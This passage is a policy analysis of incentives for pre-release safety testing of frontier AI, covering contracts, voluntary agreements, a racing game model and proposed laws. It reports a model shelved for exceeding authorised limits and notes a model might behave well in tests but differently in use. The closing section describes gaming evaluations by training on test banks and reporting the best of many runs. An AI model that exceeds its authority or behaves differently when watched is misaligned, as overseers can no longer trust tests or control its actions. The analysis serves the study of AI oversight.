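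Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California rejected the designation under one statute as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second statute doesn't require hostile intent by the supplier, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged it not to, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,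 expects the full court to take the case. It had not decided as of November 20, and the second designation remains in force.

The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not whether Anthropic had tested it, but it still affects the incentive to test. A model usually does well in a misuse evaluation by refusing dangerous requests. In this case, the court accepted a model's refusals as evidence that the military couldn't depend on it. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing when a model will refuse, which an evaluation could measure. But a developer that wants military contracts may decide to weaken the safeguards that other agencies test.

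### What federal business is worth

There seems to be no published total for federal spending on frontier models, so it can't be compared directly with developers' revenue, but the Pentagon contract gives some idea of scale. The developer in the running example sells $100 million a week, or $5.2 billion a year, and a $200 million contract is less than 4% of that. If half of the contract is margin, the developer earns $100 million from it, which is less than the $180 million gap for a single test. The share may be much smaller for the largest companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, about 400 times the value of its Pentagon contract.

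On the same assumptions, a purchasing preference would have to bring the developer $360 million in additional federal sales for each model it tested. A developer that released four models a year would need an additional $1.44 billion in annual sales.

Excluding untested models from contractors' government work as well would be a much stronger incentive. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure. If the loss were $2 billion and half of that were margin, avoiding it would be worth $1 billion, enough to fill the gap for five models. An exclusion on that scale would be almost as strong as a legal requirement. But Anthropic kept its restrictions despite the designation, so a developer might also refuse a test it considered too costly or intrusive.

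These figures assume that the test delays release. If an agency asks for results only when it signs a contract, the developer can release the model first and run the test while the agency does its paperwork. The test then costs $20 million instead of $220 million, and a small contract would cover it, but the public uses an untested model in the meantime. To get the test done before release, the agency would have to reject any model that went on sale before its evaluation was complete. The contract would then have to be worth the full $180 million to the developer.

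## Whether reputation and self-interest already secure testing

Frontier developers already run safety tests without any of the rewards in the previous sections, as people who see no need for new rewards would expect. A company whose model helped someone attack a hospital would lose customers and face lawsuits, and Congress might respond with a law that would cost far more to comply with than the test. A developer that understands these risks will test out of self-interest.

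In the decision rule, these feared losses are all part of L, the developer's own loss from a defect. The test in the running example would pay for itself only if lost customers and new regulation cost the developer $9 billion more than the example assumes, which is its entire margin for about three and a half years. A scandal could do that much damage if it drove away most business customers or led to a law that kept the developer's best models off the market.

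Fear of a harsher law gives a developer less incentive to test than the law's total cost would suggest, because that cost would be spread across every developer. If a disaster led to rules that cost each of five developers $3 billion, the industry would lose $15 billion, but a developer deciding whether to test would count only its own $3 billion.

### The argument for waiting

Existing law provides an argument against new rules that doesn't depend on reputation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argues in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, written for the White House science office, that laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already deal with most harm from AI. In its view, regulators know little about how the technology will develop, and a rule they adopt too early may do lasting damage. They can write a better rule after seeing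 what goes wrong. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open option value. The group adds that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, which can't easily absorb the fixed cost of legal review.

The group's main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight. Congress barred new safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, and required companies to explain the risks to passengers in writing and get their consent. The exception gave companies reason to fear stricter regulation, since one company's accident could end the moratorium for all of them. The group credits the law with helping to create an industry that now has reusable rockets and private space stations, although much of that industry carries satellites rather than passengers.

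The spaceflight precedent applies better to an AI developer's customers than to outsiders. Congress postponed rules that would have protected people who had agreed to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration could still license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public, so people living under a flight path never had to rely on a rocket company's concern for its reputation. The test in the running example mostly protects outsiders like them.

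Option value also depends on how much harm occurs while regulators learn. A chatbot that gives bad travel advice does little harm, but in the running example regulators would be learning from a $20 billion disaster. They would learn the same thing from test results at much lower cost, provided that developers run the tests and share what they find.

The Trump administration also prefers existing liability law to new rules. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, says the industry bears much of the responsibility for vetting its products before release, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But he said the government won't just "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work."

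### What developers do voluntarily

By May 2026, five developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what the underlying model can do. A company that wanted only good publicity would hardly need to provide such versions.

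The total of 40 evaluations doesn't show how much delay developers accept, because the agreements also cover tests after release and NIST doesn't break the total down by date or length. As in the running example, a test that causes no delay can be worth its price to the developer. Self-interest could therefore produce many evaluations if most of them fitted around the other work before a release, but the dispute is about tests that would delay the release.

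A clearer case of accepting delay came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. OpenAI made the decision after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly cite this case, but it shows how a developer acts after finding a defect. The developer in the running example would hold back a model for up to 40 weeks to fix a defect it knew would cost $2 billion. It would wait less than three days for a test with a 2% chance of finding such a defect. A company can therefore respond responsibly to every bad result and still not test enough. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which other tests the company considered and skipped.

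A business that gives an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions, so the defect risked losing OpenAI sales as well as harming outsiders. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which AFP had reported was going out to customers at the start of September, so it gave up only the extra income from the newer version.

### Thirty days at most

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, kept federal testing voluntary. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer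 can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- help to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise agencies to create a compulsory licence or approval. It also offers developers no payment or legal protection for taking part.

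Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. Some news reports instead describe the period as a wait before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, and three days of access would satisfy the text. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a developer doesn't have to hold back its model if the government hasn't finished. A review that held up everything else for the full 30 days would cost the developer in the running example about $214 million, but one that ran alongside the developer's own tests might cost almost nothing.

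The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about it only from officials and leaks. The tests measure hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), so a developer could complete the review without anyone testing for biological misuse. The framework reportedly exempts open models, which users can download and run themselves. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios's sources, adds that a developer's own staff can make only limited use of a model during its 30-day review. If so, taking part burdens developers more than the order suggests, because they use new models in their own research.

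Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include major AI developers, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the approach could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and their own test results.

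Secrecy also weakens reputation as an incentive. If customers can't find out which models the government tested or how they did, they can't favour the ones that did well. Outside experts also can't easily check the standard, which the NSA both sets and applies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors because developers don't pay them. Companies that haven't seen the framework can't easily judge whether to join, a problem Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised before the White House briefed developers on August 4. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework.

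It is also unclear how free a developer is to refuse. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. Forlini doesn't report how much time this added, if any. OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, so its cooperation is poor evidence that reputation would have been enough. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary among the open questions.

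Even a modest threat could change the decision. If refusing a review gave the developer in the running example a 10% chance of losing 36 weeks of sales, it would expect to lose $180 million, which equals the missing incentive. That threat can't explain the CAISI agreements of May, which came before the export controls. But developers already had other reasons to worry about regulation, and they could not have ruled out a new law at any recent point.

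### When a rival won't wait

Anthropic once pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of its safety policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic continued testing, but what it promises to do if it finds its safeguards inadequate now depends on how far behind its competitors are.

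The main objection to relying on self-interest is that competition gives a developer with a close rival more reason to trade safety for speed. The federal framework may add to this pressure. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exempt models as cheaper, so a closed developer that waits for the government may lose customers to competitors that don't have to wait. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complains that the exemption "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

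The administration cites the same race as an argument against restrictions. Trump says he doesn't want the United States to "come in second to China", and Kupor says that slowing down at home wouldn't stop adversaries. If competition is intense enough to make a government-imposed delay too risky, it must also discourage companies from delaying voluntarily.

### A game of racing and promising

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost c, or skips them at no cost and moves s times as fast. The two share a market income of b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions has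 a probability q of losing everything in a disaster.

The table gives each developer's average payoff per round, calculated with the paper's settings (B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5) and a disaster risk of 50%.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff | At 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − q)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 76.2 |
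| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − q)(sB/2W + b/2) | 38.5 |

If two developers both take precautions, each gets half the prize, worth 50 per round, plus 2 in market income, minus 1 for the precautions, for a total of 51. If one skips the precautions, it wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 per round, and it earns 2.4 in market income. The risk of disaster halves its total from 152.4 to 76.2. The safe developer loses the race and is left with 0.6 per round.

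A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Yet each earns 38.5 when both are unsafe and would earn 51 if both took precautions, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the full model, a hundred developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, so unsafe behaviour spreads.

At the paper's speed of 1.5, the conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers learn to be safe without outside pressure because racing so often ruins them. Below it, both earn more by racing, and at a 20% risk two unsafe developers get 61.6 each. For any speed s, the range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions made a developer only 10% faster, the range would be about 9% to 70%. Even a small speed advantage can therefore cause the conflict, because the winner takes the whole prize.

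Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be safe. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and a company that breaks one can be slowed down as a penalty. Developers can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | Promises? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |
| Free-rider | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
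| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open racer | No | Always unsafe |
| Always safe | No | Always safe |

Promises work when enforcers can punish cheats at little loss to themselves. Two enforcers earn 51 each, minus any small deduction for making the promise. An open racer gets only 38.5 against an enforcer, because the enforcer races too, so refusing to promise is no longer worthwhile. A cheat gets 76.2 against a free-rider. Against an enforcer, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 but slows the enforcer only from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer wins. In the paper's calculations, enforcers take over in the lower part of the risk range where the conflict arises, and developers that are always safe take over at higher risks.

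Promises begin to fail when punishing a cheat greatly slows the enforcer. If both lose the same amount of speed, the enforcer stops completely while the cheat still finishes slowly, so some cheats survive. A regulator can punish cheats without slowing honest companies, and the paper finds similar benefits when one does, though a weaker penalty produces less safety. Any penalty also requires somebody to notice the cheating. In the model, developers see what their rivals did in the previous round, but real competitors can't easily see which tests a company has skipped.

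According to Han and colleagues, the advantage of promises is that companies can decline to make them. A regulator that punished every unsafe developer would also discourage racing when the risk is low and both developers gain from it. But the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. At a 20% risk, racing earns the pair 21.2 more per round than being safe, but society would still want precautions if outsiders' expected losses were greater than that. A voluntary agreement can stop developers from hurting one another by racing, but it gives them no reason to consider H, the harm to everyone else.

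In the running example, a developer that waits four weeks loses $200 million in margin, of which $120 million might go to rivals. If every developer promised to run the test and did so, none would lose sales to a rival, and each developer's cost would fall from $220 million to $100 million. Each would still expect only $40 million in benefit, so the agreement would close two-thirds of the gap and leave $60 million for some reward, liability or law to supply. Agreement is also harder to reach among five developers than between two. If each independently had a 90% chance of joining, all five would join only 59% of the time.

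### Promises to the White House

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also promised to hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams running the controls. The accord covers more dangers than the federal review of hacking ability.

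Trump called the accord morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the White House said in December that the companies would have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and wanted the committee to meet by January 31, 2027. The committee will assess whether the companies are keeping the accord. Competent auditors could expose a broken promise, which the game requires, but a voluntary accord leaves punishment to customers, investors and public opinion. Han and colleagues suggest reputational damage as one possible penalty, which could work here if the committee publishes its findings.

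The companies are also making these promises while the government considers new rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force has 120 days to report on AI risks, and its charter proposes examining whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. If the 120 days run from the announcement on October 4, the report is due on February 1, 2027, the day after the deadline for the committee's first meeting. Companies will have an unusually strong reason to keep their promises until then, so their conduct will be a poor guide to what they would do if no new law were being considered.

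## Requiring evaluation by law before release

Developers can turn down rewards, government contracts and voluntary agreements, but they can't lawfully ignore a requirement that applies to every company selling in the country. People who favour such a requirement see rewards as a supplement at most, since the developers most inclined to take risks are also the most likely to decline them.

A legal requirement puts everything the model would earn at stake and makes waiting cheaper. In the running example, rivals would no longer take $120 million of the developer's sales while it tested, so the test would cost it $100 million instead of $220 million. The same would be true under a voluntary agreement that every developer kept. The developer would still end up $60 million worse off, but it would earn that back in just over a week.

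The saving depends on how many rivals the law covers. If a quarter of the $120 million went to models it doesn't cover, such as foreign ones that customers can download, the test would cost $130 million.

A developer that loses sales because it tests its models while competitors don't has a reason to want a law requiring all of them to test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models in the United States, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the idea's public supporters. In 2026, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release.

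### Third Way's case for mandatory review

Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory review in *Check Before Launch*, written for Third Way, a centre-left American think tank. He points out that developers can stop submitting models to CAISI whenever they like, and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. That budget is less than the direct cost of the single test in the running example. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

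Sexton also argues that the US government can already veto releases, but has no rules for doing so. His example is the June export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, which came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told administration officials. By his account, no systematic evaluation preceded the order, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced nothing comparable. An unpredictable veto is also a poor incentive for evaluation, because developers can't tell which tests would help them avoid it.

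His comparison with other products is less convincing. He says the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Medicines and reactors need a licence, but American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator checks some of them later and can order recalls. Most current proposals for AI are closer to the system for cars.

### How an approval gate produces evidence

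*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go further. A law that requires tests but leaves the decision to the firm doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a licence that a firm can get without testing.

The regulator usually wants more assurance than the firm does, so firms test more than they otherwise would. In the running example, an untested model has a 5% chance of a serious defect, and the developer releases it anyway. Suppose a regulator refuses any model with more than a 1.5% chance of a serious defect, and the developer can run several tests in sequence. Each test finds 40% of the remaining defects, which the developer then fixes.

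| Tests completed | Remaining chance of a defect | Expected harm that the latest test prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 3% | $440 million |
| 2 | 1.8% | $264 million |
| 3 | 1.1% | $158 million |
| 4 | 0.6% | $95 million |

The developer has to run three tests to get its licence. If each costs $100 million, all three are worth running and a fourth isn't, so the regulator has chosen its limit well. A limit of 1% would have forced the developer to run the fourth test.

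A veto also affects how well firms test. Because the regulator needs particular results to make its decision, it can specify how firms should obtain them. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn the most from their newest drugs, so even a profitable company wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next product. This incentive might be stronger for AI developers, which replace their models every few months.

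An approval gate also keeps a model that nobody knows to be safe or dangerous off the market until the developer produces evidence. If the government could block only models it can show to be dangerous, the untested model would go on sale.

In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The manufacturer had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Under a law Congress passed the next year, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for the agency's approval.

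### Why frontier AI fits the model badly

Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval works well for drugs, and they doubt that it would transfer easily to frontier AI. One problem is deciding what the regulator has approved. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may change what it can do. A developer that updates its model weekly would always be waiting for a licence if every change needed a new one. But if changes needed no new licence, a developer could get approval for a weak version and add the dangerous abilities afterwards.

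The risks are also harder to measure. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often a drug causes it. Nobody can fill in the table above for a real AI model, and testers may not have thought of the most important danger. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test but differently in use.

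Regulators may not know which tests an AI developer has run, because the developer can run them on its own computers and tell nobody. Drug trials are difficult to hide because they involve hospitals, outside scientists and public agencies. The US government employs more than 60,000 bank examiners, while only a few hundred people work in frontier AI evaluation. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete studies once a drug is on sale. Companies made 85 commitments to run further studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26.

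Finally, a failed drug can be stored without hurting anyone, but an unreleased model can be stolen, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can also do harm before its release. An evaluation required only at release comes too late to prevent either.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could alert a regulator, and few companies can afford to train one. They expect regulators to learn some of what they would need to know from less demanding rules and better tests.

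### A licence in stages

*Certified Safe* puts the first gate before training. Its design follows the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train. It has to forecast the model's abilities and agree to safety and security measures.
2. While training is under way, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
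3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that sets out the conditions for releasing it and the precautions the developer must keep up.

Agreeing on the tests during training could shorten the wait at the end. In the running example, each week saved is worth $20 million to the developer, even if its rivals are waiting too. But the regulator would have to write most of its requirements before anyone knew what the model could do. *Certified Safe* itself lists a complete set of requirements, and reliable experiments to check them, among the main unsolved problems.

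Aviation regulators learned what to require from decades of accidents, but they still make mistakes. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the main House bill on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its demands grow with the company:

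- Every such developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, or before. The report includes the results of any tests for catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for testing its models and follow it. The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for these plans.
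- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed private verifier, which reports on its safety practices at least every six months.

The developer still decides when to release a model. Sexton criticizes the bill for not requiring anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether to block it. A company that released four models a year could release two between the verifier's regular reports, although the department can demand an extra assessment at any time.

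The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The untested model in the running example has a 5% chance of causing $22 billion of harm, or $1.1 billion in expectation. It earns its developer $2.6 billion a year, before counting what customers gain. It could therefore pass untested, even though a $100 million test would prevent $440 million of expected harm. The Commerce Department could fix this by naming particular tests in its minimum requirements.

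The fines are small for the largest companies. A violation costs up to $1 million a day, while the developer in the example earns about $7 million a day. If it skipped a required test and was fined the maximum for four weeks, it would owe $28 million, much less than the cost of the test. The bill also lets the attorney general seek a court order to comply, which would be a more serious threat.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the secretary can renew after a new finding. A provisional order and a final one would together cost the developer in the example nearly $1 billion. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the same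 grounds, so the bill would probably rule out another order like the one against Fable 5.

However, the government would have to justify its order with evidence, and a developer that hasn't tested its model has less evidence to hand over. The private verifier is supposed to make up for this. It can see the developer's records, and it must tell the secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

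### The Senate draft, Europe and California

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a draft bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators hadn't agreed on who would run the tests, and they published no text.

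Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This resembles negligence law, but has the important advantage that the secretary could ask why a developer had skipped a test without waiting for someone to be hurt or having to prove what the test would have found.

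The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't make them wait for approval. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing a model, or ordering a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, 3% is $156 million, which is more than the test costs when everybody complies. But a company that broke the rule while its rivals waited might win enough of their customers to cover the fine.

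California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish their safety plans, follow them, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation but can't block a release. Since the law sets no minimum for the tests, a developer with an undemanding plan can comply easily. Disclosure does make it harder for a developer to skip a test it has publicly promised.

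| Measure | Testing it requires | What the government can block | Effect on US state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Tests in the developer's plan, subject to federal minimums | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Certain models it judges unsafe | Overrides state AI laws |
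| EU AI Act | Evaluation for systemic risks | Models whose developers don't deal with serious risks | None |
| California's SB 53 | Tests in the developer's own plan | Nothing | Is itself a state law |

In all four cases, a developer can release a model unless the government steps in, so none of them is approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it.

### After the November elections

No federal bill had passed by early December. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the Senate talks had stalled before the elections. The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

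Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Cruz has said he hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

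State law is the hardest point. The FRONTIER Act's override of state law targets SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text wasn't yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she may proceed without Obernolte.

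Freedom from state rules rewards developers for accepting federal ones, so the new version gives them less reason to support the bill. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that states need to respond to new risks. Both spoke on a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia criticised the three-year override in an earlier draft, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The override in the introduced bill has no time limit.

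### Objections to an "FDA for AI"

Critics of requiring approval, including the libertarian Cato Institute, object that nobody has defined what makes a model safe. Without a clear standard, a regulator could refuse a model for political reasons, or approve one because its developer had friends in government.

A law could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to run a test without requiring them to pass it. A developer that would not test voluntarily may still delay a release to fix a defect once it knew about it, so it needs only a requirement to look for defects. The power to block a release becomes necessary when nearly all the harm would fall on other people, because the developer might then find a serious defect and release the model anyway.

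Critics also warn that reviews will delay useful products. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years, an example Sexton himself cites. In the running example, society would accept a delay of about eight weeks for one test, so a six-month review would do more harm than good. Congress could set a deadline after which the developer may release its model, as it did for drugs in 1938. But if the regulator were short of staff, dangerous models would be released without having been reviewed.

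Compliance costs could also protect established companies. A $20 million test is 0.4% of annual sales for the developer in the example, but 20% for a start-up with sales of $100 million. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by placing most of its duties on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. But a small company's model can be just as dangerous, and as training methods improve, more companies will be able to build such models with less money and computing power. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with only a few large firms, which is what these critics want to avoid.

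Requiring a licence to release software might also violate the right to free speech in the United States. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption code was protected speech, and that the government couldn't make its author get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew that opinion and never issued a final ruling. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed. The same reasoning could support a rule against models that help people make pathogens. Such a rule would probably be easier to defend when a company sells access to a model than when a researcher publishes one for anyone to download.

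### A legal minimum with rewards on top

A legal minimum can make it much cheaper to reward further testing. Suppose the law requires one test and a four-week wait. The developer in the example can run a second test during the same four weeks and pay only the direct cost of $20 million. That test would reduce the developer's own expected losses by $24 million, so it needs no reward. A third test would save it about $14 million, so a tax credit of $6 million would be enough. Without the law, the developer needed $180 million to run even one test. The calculation assumes that the tests can run at the same time and that the developer can find enough evaluators.

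A compulsory review would also make two of the earlier rewards workable, faster review and the auction that Bornstein and colleagues propose.

Lawmakers could also combine liability with a legal minimum for testing. Under the strict liability in Trahan's CLAIM Act, a developer that passed every required test would still have a reason to look for dangers those tests missed. The legal minimum would bind developers that couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster that a test might prevent.

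## Whether a rewarded evaluation is an honest one

The reward calculations so far depend on the developer running the test the government intended. In the running example, a reward of $180 million is just enough for the developer to break even on that test. But if the developer can earn the same reward with an empty evaluation that costs $1 million, causes no delay and finds nothing, it comes out $179 million ahead.

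The developer will prefer the real test only if it expects cheating to cost it at least $179 million. If the chance of being caught is 20%, getting caught must cost it about $900 million, five times the reward. Taking back only the reward is therefore a weak penalty. Liability shields and government contracts create the same temptation, and a legal requirement creates a stronger one, because passing is then worth everything the model will earn.

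### Passing without becoming safer

A developer can look for a lenient evaluator. If several firms sell equally valuable certificates, it has no reason to hire the one most likely to delay its release, so an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for good ratings and competition pushed the rating agencies towards leniency.

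A developer can fool even a strict evaluator by training its model to pass the test. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The developer assembles the question banks, with at least 500 questions of each kind. It could train the model to pass on those questions without changing how the model responds to dangerous requests outside the banks.

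A developer can also run an honest test many times and report only the best result. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test. In ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, before it released Llama 4. That ranking doesn't measure safety, but the same method would work on a safety test.

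Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Even if a regulator assigns the evaluator, the developer can still train for a test it has seen. Keeping the questions secret prevents that, but the developer can still withhold bad results.

### Licensing the evaluators

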